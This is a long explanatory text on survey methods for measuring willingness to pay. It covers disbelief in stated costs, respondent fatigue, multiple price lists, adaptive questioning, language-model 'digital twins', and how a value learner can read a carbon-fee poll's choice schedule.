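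In a survey about the reliability of drinking water, Lloyd-Smith, Adamowicz and Dupont (2019), in *Incorporating Stated Consequentiality Questions in Stated Preference Research*, asked some people before the vote and others after it whether they thought the survey would affect policy. The order changed the answers substantially. Börger and colleagues add that more people dismissed the survey as having no effect when the question came after the vote. Once Lloyd-Smith and colleagues allowed for hidden attitudes that might influence both the vote and people's beliefs about the survey's effect, those beliefs no longer had a significant effect on how people voted.

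This is the best evidence for rationalisation, though it concerns belief in the survey's influence rather than in a cost. The surveys that Groothuis and Whitehead studied seem to support the same conclusion. In Michigan, where the belief question followed the vote, people who had seen a higher amount were less likely to think that enough others would donate. In North Carolina, where the belief question came first, the amount made no difference. But the surveys differed in many other respects, and only the Michigan belief question repeated the amount. Respondents could also reasonably expect fewer people to give $200 than $25 without rationalising their own vote.

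In the Norwegian results, higher taxes made people less likely to believe that they would have to pay. In one of two analyses, higher taxes also made them more likely to believe that their answers would influence the decision. People who only wanted to justify a no vote, or who distrusted everything about the survey, would have little reason to shift their answers to the two questions in opposite directions. Börger and colleagues nevertheless found signs that unmeasured attitudes affected both the votes and the reported beliefs, and they note that nobody has validated the belief questions.

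A value learner risks overcorrecting for disbelief. The average willingness to pay in the Florida survey was $3,630, and among people who accepted both the cost and the benefit it was $6,109. If disbelief alone explains the gap, the learner should raise its estimate for the whole population by about two thirds. If people who value wetlands more are also more inclined to trust a survey about them, much of the gap is a real difference in values, and the correction would overestimate how much sceptics value wetlands. Hwang didn't assign beliefs at random, so the data fit both explanations.

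An experiment that gives only some respondents extra information could separate the two. For example, a random half could be shown a contractor's signed quotation for the safety measure. Börger and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Herriges and colleagues (2010), who gave half their sample a letter from a government official and a magazine article stressing how much the survey mattered. They concluded that hidden characteristics affected both beliefs and votes. A quotation might also make the safety measure seem better, so it should deal only with the price.

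A less demanding precaution is to ask people for their own estimate before they see any cost, when they can't yet be defending an answer. Asking again after each of two different stated costs would show how far their estimate had moved. If a person expects to pay $50 when told $20 and $70 when told $60, a $40 rise in the stated cost has raised the expected cost by $20, so t is one half and the original estimate works out at $80. If that matches the figure they gave at the start, the learner has some reason to trust the model for this person. People who simply add 25% to every figure would fail the check.

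### Which remedies work?

Disbelief disappears if the stated cost is true and respondents know it, as in the Tennessee tree-planting votes, but a value learner can seldom arrange this. A credible way of collecting the money helps somewhat. In the Boulder survey, belief in the stated amount was 21 percentage points higher for a tax than for an individual donation, probably because a government can set a tax and make everyone pay it. But 42% still expected the tax to differ from the stated figure, and belief was even lower in the Florida survey, which also used a tax. A payment method can convince people that they will be charged without convincing them of the amount.

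Respondents might find a stated cost of $20 more believable if they knew why they would owe that amount. Researchers usually choose stated costs for statistical precision, and Flores and Strong describe the resulting figures as "essentially fictitious". They propose using a total project cost that experts can defend and varying who pays it. Suppose a project costs $10 million and serves a town of 100,000 taxpayers. If the town pays for everything, each taxpayer owes $100. If the town pays 20% and the national government pays the rest, each owes about $20, because the national share comes to only a few cents per person. The researcher can then present any local cost per taxpayer up to $100 without inventing a price or suggesting that a lower cost means a worse project.

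Flores and Strong didn't test the proposal, and they admit that it suits only projects for which cost sharing is plausible. Because it also involves other taxpayers, some respondents may object to the rest of the country paying a town's costs. The German study of carbon prices offers indirect support for giving reasons, since few respondents called their personal figure implausible. However, respondents can find a figure plausible without expecting to pay it.

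Announcing a range in advance is another way to explain why the cost varies. It made answers more consistent at the Sicilian nature reserve, but respondents can answer consistently without believing the costs they are told. Someone who expects to pay $90, for example, can give perfectly consistent answers to a range of $20 to $60. Describing the cost as uncertain improves the incentive to answer truthfully, but it doesn't necessarily make people accept each figure.

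Researchers can also ask people to suspend their disbelief, with a sentence such as "Please answer as if the cost were $60, even if you think that unlikely." This is easy to add and doesn't deceive respondents, but the evidence from similar instructions is discouraging. Börger and colleagues report that scripts meant to convince respondents that a survey matters have rarely succeeded in the field, although the findings are mixed. Setting a belief aside may be easier than adopting a new one, as those scripts require, so this instruction needs to be tested separately.

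The last remedy is to try to correct the results afterwards for respondents who replaced the stated assumptions with their own. Cameron and colleagues did this in an American survey about programmes to reduce the risk of serious illness. Each description said when the illness would begin. After each choice, respondents indicated when they thought the programme would start to benefit them, or that it never would. The researchers measured the gap between the two dates across 15,040 descriptions, estimated how it affected choices, and calculated what people would have chosen with no gap.

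The correction changed estimated willingness to pay substantially, mostly raising it for illnesses that would begin at once and mostly lowering it for illnesses 20 years away. The most striking change was for 60-year-olds facing a long and fatal illness with immediate onset, whose estimated willingness to pay for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk rose from less than $1 to $6.93. The corrected estimates may not be more accurate, however. The question asked when people would begin to "value highly" the benefits, which is not quite the same as when they expected the benefits to start, and the researchers acknowledge that the answers may not be independent of willingness to pay.

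The best-supported approaches are a credible tax and a cost that really applies. The correction shows that disbelief can matter a great deal, but not what people would have chosen if they had believed the stated cost. Whether to apply it depends on the purpose. Cameron and colleagues note that shoppers also doubt what sellers tell them, so a forecast of actual purchases should perhaps leave the doubts in. A learner used to estimate what people value at a cost it has verified should try to remove them.

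### Do several costs make disbelief better or worse?

Every survey described here that measured whether people believed a stated cost showed each person only one figure. These surveys therefore cannot show whether people would find four figures easier to accept, but the reasoning behind Flores and Strong's model suggests when they would.

In that model, people rely on their own cost estimates because a yes at $20 helps the project go ahead even if it ends up costing $80. If the learner instead promises to use the answer at $20 only if the real cost is $20, someone who expects $80 may think that answer is unlikely to be used, but has no reason to let their estimate affect it. The person in the first row of the earlier table, whose switching point appeared to be $20, would now say yes at $20 and $40 and no at $60, which is correct for someone who would pay up to $50.

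Respondents can accept a stated cost because they are promised that their answer will apply only if that cost turns out to be correct. A single question can include this promise too: "If the bill turns out to be $20, and only then, should we go ahead?" A list makes the promise easier to understand, because respondents can see that the other possible costs have their own rows. With a list, the researcher also doesn't have to present a doubtful figure as a fact. In the tree-planting experiment, results from the binding list closely matched those from the single votes, which is reassuring about lists that people believe will count.

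Without such a promise, stating several costs could easily make the problem worse. At most one of four figures can be true, so the respondent may conclude that the researcher does not know what the measure costs. In the model, this raises σ² and lowers trust in every row. A respondent might also treat the list as a forecast and assume the average cost. For $20, $40, $60 and $100, the average is $55, and someone who assumes that figure throughout could give the same answer four times, which the learner might mistake for indifference to money.

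A fair test would first ask people for their own cost estimates, then randomly give each person one cost stated as a fact, one cost stated as a supposition, or a list of costs with a promise attached. If the promise works, people's own estimates should predict their answers at $60 less well in the group given the list than in the group given a cost as fact. The estimates may still predict those answers a little, because people who dislike a measure often think it is expensive.

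The choice of costs may also affect whether respondents believe them. Flores and Strong suspect that people ignore amounts far from what they expect, such as $100 or $1 per household for a national programme that should cost a few million dollars in total. The highest cost was 24 times the lowest in Florida and 14 times the lowest in Norway. People are less likely to disbelieve a list that stays within the $20 to $60 range that experts defend. Such a list doesn't show who would pay $100, but the learner will need to know that only if the experts turn out to be wrong.

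## How much can respondents be asked?

Extending a list of costs from $60 to $100 adds only a question or two, but the burden grows much faster when a survey also varies delay and risk. A survey can take too long, require too many respondents, or describe costs that respondents can't easily imagine. Reducing one of these problems often makes another worse.

The demand on respondents' time is the easiest to calculate. If a person's answer changes only once as the cost rises, a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possible range for the switching point. For example, 15 costs from $10 to $150, in steps of $10, divide the possible switching points into 16 intervals. The first question asks about $80 and the second about $40 or $120. Four questions leave only one interval, because 2⁴ = 16, whereas a full price list takes 15 answers to find the same interval. Four questions are easy to answer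 for one safety measure, but a value learner would need 200 answers from each person to build schedules for 50 measures.

The number of people matters more when costs have several parts. Five levels each of money, delay and risk make 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 people and a share near one half, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points. Reaching that margin for each of the 125 combinations takes 62,500 people if each person sees only one, and halving it would take 250,000. If each person judged ten combinations, 6,250 people would be enough for the 4.4-point margin, but each would have ten times as much to do.

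We can't calculate how hard a cost is to imagine. Most people can work out what $60 would do to their monthly budget, but few have ever paid to lower a risk from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Practice may help. When Bateman and colleagues asked people to value a series of unfamiliar goods, the first valuations showed anchoring and were inconsistent between one question and its follow-up, but both problems disappeared after several rounds. More questions could therefore make unfamiliar costs easier to judge, if people don't tire first.

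### Do people get tired?

For years, researchers who wanted short surveys cited a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which people made up to 16 choices in a row and chose more erratically as they went on. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) revisited the subject in *Not bored yet*, using five travel surveys that had shown each person the choices in random order so that harder questions didn't cluster at the end.

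| Survey | People | Choices each | What changed during the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road, Atlanta | 3,819 | 8 | Choices became less erratic in one of three samples |
| Rail travel, Britain | 397 | 15 | Some signs of learning; time, safety and cost came to matter more, by different amounts |
| Travel time, Denmark | 2,197 | Up to 8 | An early tendency to pick the left-hand option faded |
| Motorway routes, Sydney | 442 | 16 | No steady decline; commuters became more sensitive to cost |
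| Routes in another Australian city | 304 | 16 | Possible signs of learning |

None of the surveys showed a clear trend towards more random answers. In Denmark, the first choice was the least informative for people who weren't commuting. They picked the left-hand option so often that travel time had no statistically significant effect, and they appeared to value their time much less than in their later answers. Armstrong wanted the first answer to a hypothetical because nothing has yet influenced it, but a first answer may also come from someone who hasn't worked out how to read the question. A practice question about something unrelated would help without mentioning any costs of the safety measure.

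Political scientists have tested longer series. In 2015, they paid 4,921 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to make 30 choices between pairs of invented presidential candidates. A candidate's party changed the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. The effect of education fell from 19 points to 15 and then 14. Most of each decline came between the first and second choices, so fatigue is an unlikely cause. A sample of 1,613 people from a commercial panel gave similar results. In companion experiments, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) found that adding features to each choice made careless answers only modestly more common.

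Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) summarises three studies with 32 choices each. The researchers asked people how tired they were, included trap questions, and checked how well a statistical model fitted the answers. They found some fatigue but thought it mattered little in practice. Sawtooth sells software for such surveys, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion matches the academic results.

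These findings make 10 or 15 questions look safe for paid respondents and familiar subjects. They are less reassuring about a complicated policy that respondents have never thought about before. Most of the tests measure random error, but a tired person may instead adopt a simple rule. Someone who decides halfway through to pick the cheapest option every time will answer very consistently, which could look like learning in the tests. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on fewer features could be a sign of either fatigue or learning.

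Rising sensitivity to cost is a problem even if nobody is tired. If respondents give each dollar more weight as the survey goes on but don't value the benefit more, their willingness to pay falls. A learner should therefore record each answer's position in the survey.

### People who switch back and forth

Price lists can reveal likely mistakes, such as saying no at $40 and then yes at $60. In *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, Jack, McDermott and Sautmann (2022) gave 506 people in Cape Town ten choices between cash and a voucher for prepaid electricity. As the relative value of the two options changed, 46% of people switched once, about 30% never switched and 24% switched more than once. A third of those who switched more than once switched exactly three times, as they would after making one slip and correcting it.

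Error rates vary widely. In a review of 54 studies that used lists to measure attitudes to risk, 17.1% of observations contained an inconsistency. In a postal survey of American energy customers, the figure was 2.4%. Jack and colleagues cite research in which people who scored low on a mathematics test made inconsistent choices about four times as often as others.

Researchers often drop inconsistent respondents. In Cape Town, this would have removed 117 of the 506 people. Where mathematical ability affects consistency, those removed will tend to be less numerate. A value learner trained on the rest would learn less about the preferences of people who find numbers difficult. These people may also have more trouble protecting their own interests when costs are complicated.

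Other researchers prevent inconsistent answers by asking only for the switching point, or by ending the list at the first switch. People still make mistakes, but nobody can detect the mistakes, so the learner will treat careless answers as differences in values. Ending at the first switch also biases the result. On a list that runs from the lowest cost to the highest, one mistaken "no" ends the questions and makes the person's limit look too low. People who notice that switching ends the questions also have a reason to switch early.

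The table shows how these choices affected the average extra amount people in Cape Town would give up to get the voucher instead of cash. The largest voucher was worth 100 rand. Jack and colleagues randomly varied whether the voucher started out as the more valuable option.

| Treatment of the answers | Voucher more valuable at first | Cash more valuable at first |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone, using first and last switches | 6.4 rand | −1.6 rand |
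| Drop people who switched more than once | 8.7 rand | −3.9 rand |
| Use only the first switch | 1.8 rand | 3.7 rand |

The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of roughly 2 to 4 rand, so chance could account for some of the differences. But dropping people widened the gap between the two orders, while using only the first switch reversed that gap and could have hidden the order effect. Replacing each person's possible range with a single number was worse, because the average was −18 rand using the bottom of each range, 3 using the middle and 23 using the top.

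Jack and colleagues instead keep every answer and fit a model that allows for mistakes. The model estimates an average of 4 rand and separates variation in people's preferences (standard deviation 42 rand) from errors in their individual choices (standard deviation 23 rand). They recommend such lists for measuring averages but warn against calculating one person's willingness to pay when errors are this common. A learner acting for an individual would need to ask that person again.

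Preventing mistakes is better than correcting for them. Bruner (2011), in *Multiple switching behaviour in multiple price lists*, read people a script stressing that only one of their decisions would determine their earnings. With the script, 2.3% of people switched more than once in one format and 6.7% in another, compared with 13.3% and 25.8% without it. The study had only 76 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the script takes very little time. Multiple switching also fell when Yu, Zhang and Zuo (2021), in *Multiple Switching and Data Quality in the Multiple Price List*, encouraged people to review their answers. In another study that Jack and colleagues describe, researchers almost eliminated it by asking each question four times and explaining what each answer would mean for take-home pay. This makes the survey four times as long, so it suits a short list about an important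 decision.

### Choosing the next cost from the last answer

The four-question search described earlier is a simple form of adaptive questioning, in which each answer determines what the person sees next. Manski and Molinari (2008) studied the trade-off in surveys that use an opening answer to decide whether to ask further questions. Skipping questions saves time and money but worsens the problems caused by missing or mistaken answers.

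Suppose someone would pay up to $45 for the safety measure but says yes at $80 by mistake. The search moves up to $120, then down to $100 and $90. The person correctly says no each time, and the search puts their limit between $80 and $90. The four answers are consistent, so the error can't be detected from them. On a full list, the same mistake would appear as a single yes among the noes. If people make mistakes on 5% of questions, about 19% will make at least one in a four-question search.

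A better method treats each answer as evidence and doesn't permanently rule out any interval. If all 16 intervals are equally likely at first and the error rate is 5%, the four answers give a 68% chance that the limit is between $80 and $90 and a 28% chance that it is below $80. The 28% chance is high enough to justify another question at $70 or $80, which would probably expose the mistake.

*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* describes a general version of this approach. The researcher specifies a model of preferences and a probability for each possible set of parameter values. After each answer, a computer updates these probabilities and picks the next question expected to provide the most information. In simulations, the estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a survey of 2,000 Americans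 that used real payments, DOSE was also faster, and its estimates of attitudes to risk and delay were more stable over time.

The evidence concerns lotteries and delayed payments, so it doesn't show how well DOSE would work for unfamiliar costs. The method also depends on its starting model. If the model assumes that everyone has a single switching point, DOSE won't choose questions to identify people who distrust cheap safety equipment and say yes only in the middle of the range. In principle, people could also misreport early answers to get better offers later, but they would have to understand how the computer chooses its questions. Asking a few people the full list would show whether the model misses common patterns.

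### Sharing the questions among people

Researchers can also give each respondent a small part of the survey and combine the results. The 125 combinations of money, delay and risk contain only 15 separate levels. If their effects add together, researchers can estimate the effect of each level without measuring every combination.

| What researchers estimate, with 500 answers for each | Answers needed | People needed at 10 answers each |
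|---|---|---|
| All 125 combinations | 62,500 | 6,250 |
| The 15 levels, assuming that costs add up | 2,500 | 250 |

Each answer in the second row counts three times, once each for its levels of money, delay and risk. The margins would be somewhat wider than 4.4 points because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

The smaller survey works only if people dislike a week's delay as much at $20 as at $100. If they accept delay when the measure is cheap but resent it when they have paid a lot, the survey will be inaccurate for the expensive, slow version. Researchers can check this by asking more people about a few combinations where they expect price and delay to interact.

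Combining answers to predict an individual's choices also assumes that similar people have similar values. If a learner has only one answer from someone, a yes at $20, it might estimate their answer at $60 from other people who accepted $20. This works badly for unusual people. If half of a population would pay up to $30 and the other half up to $90, the average limit is $60, and using that figure for everyone would be wrong by $30 for each person. More detailed models allow for such groups, but they can place someone in a group only by using that person's own answers.

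### Predicting unasked answers with language models

A language model could in principle fill in the rest of a person's schedule from what they have already said. Researchers call such a simulation a digital twin. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tested this with 40 questions about whether people would buy a product at a stated price. The people had also answered hundreds of other questions. The researchers compared the models' predictions for 30 people and 20 products with the answers people gave in two survey rounds.

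| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano, reading all of the person's other answers | 56–57% |
| gpt-5.4, reading the same answers | About 61% |
| gpt-5.4-nano, given 7 relevant answers and a rule for using them | 62–63% |
| Simple decision tree, trained on human purchase answers | 68.5% |
| The person's own answers in the other round | 85% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The decision tree did best, but it was still right 65.2% of the time when the researchers gave it the profiles of randomly chosen other people. Using the person's own profile therefore added only 3.3 percentage points, and the tree's accuracy came mainly from predicting how people in general respond to the products and prices. A learner that filled in schedules this way would be guessing what a typical person wants.

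Better summaries of people's answers help a little. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) sorted the survey histories of 100 people into their background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate options. This raised accuracy on the price questions by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points over an unstructured summary of the same length. Newer and larger models may do better, but moving from gpt-5.4-nano to gpt-5.4 closed only a small part of the gap with people's own consistency.

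Interviews may provide better material. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results for simulated respondents that researchers built from interviews. Their accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, was 0.83, or 0.86 with survey answers added. Simulated respondents built only from demographic details scored 0.74. In economic games, which are closer to decisions about costs, the interview-based respondents scored 0.66. These scores are divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so they look higher than ordinary percentages. On the same scale, random guessing in the product survey would score 0.59 and the best language-model result 0.74.

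A language model could also conduct the interview. It could ask why someone's answer changed at $60 and find out that they had misread a yearly charge as a monthly one. This would save interviewers' time but not respondents'. The model would base its follow-up questions on its reading of the first answers, so an early misunderstanding could affect the questions that follow, as a mistake does in an adaptive list. The model might also influence people by describing $60 as cheap.

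When a model predicts answers, its assumptions about prices can affect the choice schedule. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised November 2025), Gui and Toubia gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of 40 grocery and household products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. When they raised the stated price, the model also assumed that the customer had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. Its simulated customers bought most at mid-range prices, whereas 991 real people bought less as prices rose.

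Here the model reads the stated cost as news and draws inferences from it. The prompt doesn't say whether someone set the price at random or it happened to be that high, and Gui and Toubia argue that even a perfect model can't answer correctly for both cases from the same words. Adding details can create new problems. When they told the model the price of a competing drink, its simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor.

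With the ordinary prompt, the model's predicted share of buyers was off by an average of 53 percentage points, worse than predicting 50% every time. Telling the model that the researchers had drawn the price at random reduced the error to 40 points. Training it on people's answers about other kinds of product, while still explaining the random prices, reduced the error to 11. About 90 people saw each product at each price, so chance variation in their answers probably accounts for a few of the remaining 11 points.

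An 11-point error could be acceptable for a rough population schedule, but the training required thousands of human answers, and safety measures may resemble each other less than groceries do. For individuals, it is safer to use such predictions to choose which cost to ask about next. A bad prediction would then waste a question but wouldn't replace the person's answer.

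## How does a value learner use the answers once it adopts a cost estimate?

A choice schedule lists a handful of costs, and the estimate a value learner adopts will rarely be one of them. An American poll on carbon fees shows what the learner can do in that case. AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 3,154 adults in September 2025, with funding from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC). The pollsters asked people to suppose that Congress was going to impose a carbon fee that would raise their household's monthly energy bills by a stated amount. Each person was randomly given one of six amounts and could support the law, oppose it or do neither.

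| Monthly cost | People asked | Support | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 503 | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| $10 | 558 | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| $20 | 528 | 29% | 28% | 42% |
| $40 | 540 | 24% | 27% | 48% |
| $75 | 497 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| $100 | 527 | 22% | 31% | 47% |

Suppose the learner adopts an estimate of $30 a month. Nobody in the poll saw that figure, but it is halfway between $20 and $40, so interpolating along a straight line between those two rows gives 26.5% support. If support never rises with cost, the share at $30 must be between 24% and 29%, so the result depends little on the line being straight.

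Chance is a bigger source of error. The poll's overall margin of error, 2.4 points, is about 1.4 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. If the same ratio holds within each row, a share near 27% could be off by about five points.

### When support rises with the cost

Support fell to 18% at $75 and then rose to 22% at $100. The rise is probably due to chance, because two groups of this size with identical views would differ by four points or more about a quarter of the time. A learner that took these figures literally would expect a $100 fee to be more popular than a $75 one.

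The usual remedy is to pool the two groups. Together they contain about 205 supporters among 1,024 people, so the learner uses 20% as the level of support at both costs. Whitehead and colleagues describe the general rule, which is to keep merging groups with neighbouring costs until support never rises as the cost increases.

Pooling would be a mistake if people took the $100 fee as a sign of a more serious policy, and we can't rule that out from the poll. But another question in the same survey shows the risk of trusting such a rise. AP-NORC asked people to choose between a Chinese-made electric car and a similar American-made one that cost more. When the American car cost $5,000 more, 48% chose it, and when it cost $10,000 more, 53% did. Taken literally, the second figure means most people would pay the extra $10,000, whereas pooling gives 50.5%, which is too close to call. EPIC's *Public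 Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) reports that in the following year's poll, at least half still preferred the American car when it cost up to $5,000 more, but people preferred the Chinese one when the difference was $10,000.

### From a schedule to an average

Some decisions need an average willingness to pay, for example to compare a policy's total value with its total cost. The cautious calculation from the tree-planting votes, which credits people only with the highest listed cost they accept, gives what economists call the Turnbull lower bound:

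lower bound = sum of each cost × (support at that cost − support at the next cost up)

| Highest cost accepted | Share of people | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | $0.00 |
| $1 | 38 − 30 = 8% | $0.08 |
| $10 | 30 − 29 = 1% | $0.10 |
| $20 | 29 − 24 = 5% | $1.00 |
| $40 | 24 − 20 = 4% | $1.60 |
| $75 or more | 20% | $15.00 |

The average is about $18 a month, and $15 of it comes from the pooled group at the top. Crediting that group with $100 instead of $75 would raise the average to $23. If the pollsters had stopped at $40, the same answers would have produced a lower bound of $11.

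This makes the lower bound a poor way to follow opinion over time. In early 2023, support was 22% at $75 and 21% at $100, so those groups needed no pooling and the lower bound was about $24. The apparent fall of $6 by 2025 comes mostly from the pooling rule, which counted the top fifth of people as $100 each in 2023 but $75 each in 2025.

How people who neither support nor oppose the law are counted matters even more. Counting them as unwilling to pay gives the $18 figure, leaving them out gives $25, and counting them as supporters gives $39. Their share was 22% at a stated cost of $1 and 31% at $100, but it shouldn't depend on the cost if they simply had no interest in the subject. Some of them therefore seem to be people who would support a low fee and are unsure about a high one. That makes it hard to justify counting them as supporters of the high fee, though treating them all as opponents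 would be wrong too.

From the same survey, EPIC (2025) calculated that Americans would pay about $30 a month on average, but the announcement doesn't give the formula. Joining the six points with straight lines and stopping at $100 gives about $24, so the $30 calculation must count some people as willing to pay more than $100 or treat the undecided differently. Neither is unreasonable, but a learner that took $30 as a measurement would be adopting assumptions that the announcement doesn't state.

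An average also hides how much people differ. When AP-NORC (2024) announced the previous year's average of $36, EPIC's director, Michael Greenstone, pointed out that fewer than half of Americans would pay even $1. A quarter would pay a great deal, which pulled the average up.

Suppose a carbon fee would really cost each household $15 a month. Average willingness to pay is at least $18, so people as a group value the law at more than it costs them, yet only about 30% would support it. A learner that adds up dollars would recommend the fee, but one that follows the majority would not. Both use the same choice schedule, which can't settle which rule is fairer. Adding up dollars also gives richer people more influence.

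### How much depends on the curve

Many researchers fit a curve to the answers instead of adding up the rows. Whitehead and colleagues show that this works well when the data are tidy. In a textbook exercise about restoring wetlands, the share willing to pay falls from 91% at $5 to 2% at $50, and six methods of calculating willingness to pay all give estimates between $18 and $21.

The methods disagreed on real surveys. Across the 120 data sets, the lower bound averaged 332, while a common logistic method that excludes negative values averaged more than 1,000. The surveys used different currencies, so these averages are useful only for comparing methods. Removing the data sets in which the standard logistic estimate was negative narrowed the gap, but the highest average was still 617, nearly twice the lower bound.

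The carbon-fee poll has two features that cause trouble. Support is below half even at the lowest cost, and about a fifth of people still say yes at the highest. Three common curves, fitted to its six shares, give these results:

| Curve | Support at $30 | Support at $200 | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 28% | 3% | $36 on average |
| Logistic curve | 28% | 9% | About −$87 on average, or $51 after cutting off negative values |
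| Logistic curve using the logarithm of cost | 25% | 19% | About 10 cents for the median person, with no finite average |

The figure of −$87 would mean that the average American would have to be paid $87 a month to put up with the law. The logistic curve is symmetrical, so its average falls where support is 50%. Support was only 38% at $1, so the curve reaches 50% only well below zero. Cutting off the negative part gives a more plausible number, but Whitehead and colleagues object that the remaining probabilities no longer add up to one. The curve based on logarithms can't go below zero, but it falls so slowly at high costs that the average is infinite.

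The choice of method can also determine whether two groups appear to differ. Whitehead and colleagues repeated 52 comparisons from the original studies, such as whether people would pay more to avoid a larger health risk. They found that 60% of the differences were statistically significant at the 90% level with the lower bound, compared with 37% with the logistic method that excludes negative values. They warn against relying on any single method.

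Larger samples reduce the problem, and their typical survey had only about 71 people at each cost. But the carbon-fee poll had about 500 and still gives averages from −$87 to $51, so a learner can't rely on sample size alone. Using the schedule directly is safer wherever the decision allows, because all three curves put support at $30 within about two percentage points of the interpolated 26.5%.

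### Past the highest cost

At $200 the curves range from 3% to 19%, and the poll contains no evidence for choosing among them. If support never rises with cost, support at $200 could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. The people who accept $100 all give the same answer, but they may include some who would stop at $110, some who would pay $500 and some who support climate policy without paying attention to the amount.

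Asking about higher costs helps but doesn't remove the problem. In April 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) gave 1,000 registered voters a list of yearly amounts to spend on fighting climate change. Of those voters, 38% chose to spend nothing, 6% chose $1,000, and 1% chose $2,500, the highest figure. Another 8% chose "Whatever it takes".

No calculation can assign a justified dollar value to that last answer. If the learner counts it as $0, the average is about $14 a month. Counting it as $2,500 a year raises the average to $31 a month, and counting it as $10,000 a year raises it to $81. The result therefore depends mostly on the value assigned to a twelfth of the sample, and most of those people probably didn't have a sum in mind. If the adopted estimate is above every cost in the survey, the learner should ask some people about the new cost before it acts.

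The schedule also has a gap at the bottom. The poll didn't ask about a fee of $0, so we can't tell how many of the 62% who withheld support at $1 did so because of the cost. In the same survey, 56% supported a tax on companies' carbon emissions. Companies would probably pass some of that tax on to customers, but the question stated no household cost, so respondents could assume there was none. They may also think that companies ought to pay. The 18-point difference in support could therefore reflect beliefs about cost, views about responsibility or both, a confusion that stated costs are meant to prevent.

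### New estimates and old answers

If its estimate of the carbon fee rises from $30 to $60, the learner can read off about 22% instead of 26.5% without a new survey. But the answers will be older by then, and repeated rounds of the carbon-fee poll show how much their age matters.

| Poll | Support at $1 | Support at $20 | Support at $100 | EPIC's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 52% | 37% | 31% | $40 |
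| Early 2023 | 38% | 29% | 21% | $31 |
| Spring 2024 | 45% | 34% | 25% | $36 |
| September 2025 | 38% | 29% | 22% | $30 |

Support at $1 fell by 14 points between 2021 and 2025, though not steadily, and the 2021 figures are less precise because only about 230 people saw each cost. Support at the different costs tended to rise and fall together. At $20, it fell by five points between spring 2024 and September 2025, which is as large as the gap between support at $20 and at $40 in 2025. A learner that updated its cost estimate but kept using the 2024 answers could therefore make an error as large as the one it had corrected.

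The average fell again in the latest poll, which surveyed 3,424 adults in July 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). It was about $29 a month, which EPIC describes as the lowest in a decade after adjusting for inflation. Most people were still unwilling to pay a monthly fee, while 62% supported making companies pay a carbon tax.

Inflation affects the stated costs as well as the average. Someone who accepted a cost of $20 a month in 2021 agreed to give up more than $20 is worth today, so the learner should convert old costs into current prices before using them.

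### When the cost is uncertain

Often the learner's estimate is a range of possibilities. Suppose a person's switching point for the safety measure is $50 and the learner thinks the bill is equally likely to be $20 or $100. The average of the two is $60. The learner could use the schedule in three ways:

| Method | Result | Average gain to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Find out the cost, then decide | Buy at $20, refuse at $100 | $15 |
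| Decide now, using the average cost of $60 | Refuse | $0 |
| Average the answers at $20 and $100 | "50% yes" | None, because this isn't a decision |

Waiting gives the best result, and it is the only method that follows directly from the person's answers, which were yes at $20 and no at $100. Half the time the person pays $20 for something worth $50 to them, so the average gain is $15. An inspection that would reveal the bill in advance is therefore worth up to $15.

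When the decision can't wait, the learner has to compare the $50 with the average cost, which is reasonable if each extra dollar is equally burdensome. In the earlier formula, b − wk, the expected result depends only on the average of k when w is constant. The person in the example should refuse at equal odds and accept once the chance of a $20 bill is above 62.5%, because the average cost is then below $50. Experts who disagree about whether that chance is 40% or 60% don't need to settle the question, because the person should refuse in both cases.

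However, the schedule contains only choices made at fixed costs. Imagine someone who would pay up to $65 but has only $70 to spare this month. If the bill is equally likely to be $20 or $100, the average cost of $60 is below their limit, but a $100 bill could leave them unable to pay the rent. Their answers at fixed costs don't show how they feel about that risk. The learner could find out by asking whether they would go ahead at those odds.

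The averaged answer of 50% is a forecast of how likely the person is to say yes once the cost is known. A learner could easily mistake it for lukewarm support, although the person is certain of their answer at each cost. A learner could make the same mistake with a population. Suppose 60% of voters would support a law at $20 and 30% would support it at $100, and the two costs are equally likely. Average support is 45%, which suggests the law would fail, but if the cost becomes known before the vote, the law has an even chance of passing.

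Averaging is the right method when the cost varies among households in a known way. A national carbon fee that averages $25 a month might cost half of households $10 and the other half $40. Expected support is then 27%, the average of 30% support at $10 and 24% at $40. This calculation assumes that the two halves have the same values. People who drive long distances would pay more and may also have different views on climate policy, so a better survey would record how much energy each respondent uses.

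### Who chooses the estimate?

The people who disagreed about which figure to put in the survey will disagree again about which row of the schedule to use, but the schedule shows how much that choice matters. In the September 2025 poll, opponents of the carbon fee outnumbered supporters at every cost, though only narrowly at $1. A government that would adopt the fee only if supporters outnumbered opponents would therefore reject it whichever row it used.

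In spring 2024, by contrast, supporters led by 37% to 32% at $10 and trailed by 34% to 39% at $20, though both leads were small enough to be due to chance. The same government would have approved the fee on the first estimate and rejected it on the second. A disagreement among economists over whether the cost was $10 or $20 would therefore have changed the decision, but a larger one over $40 or $75 would not have.

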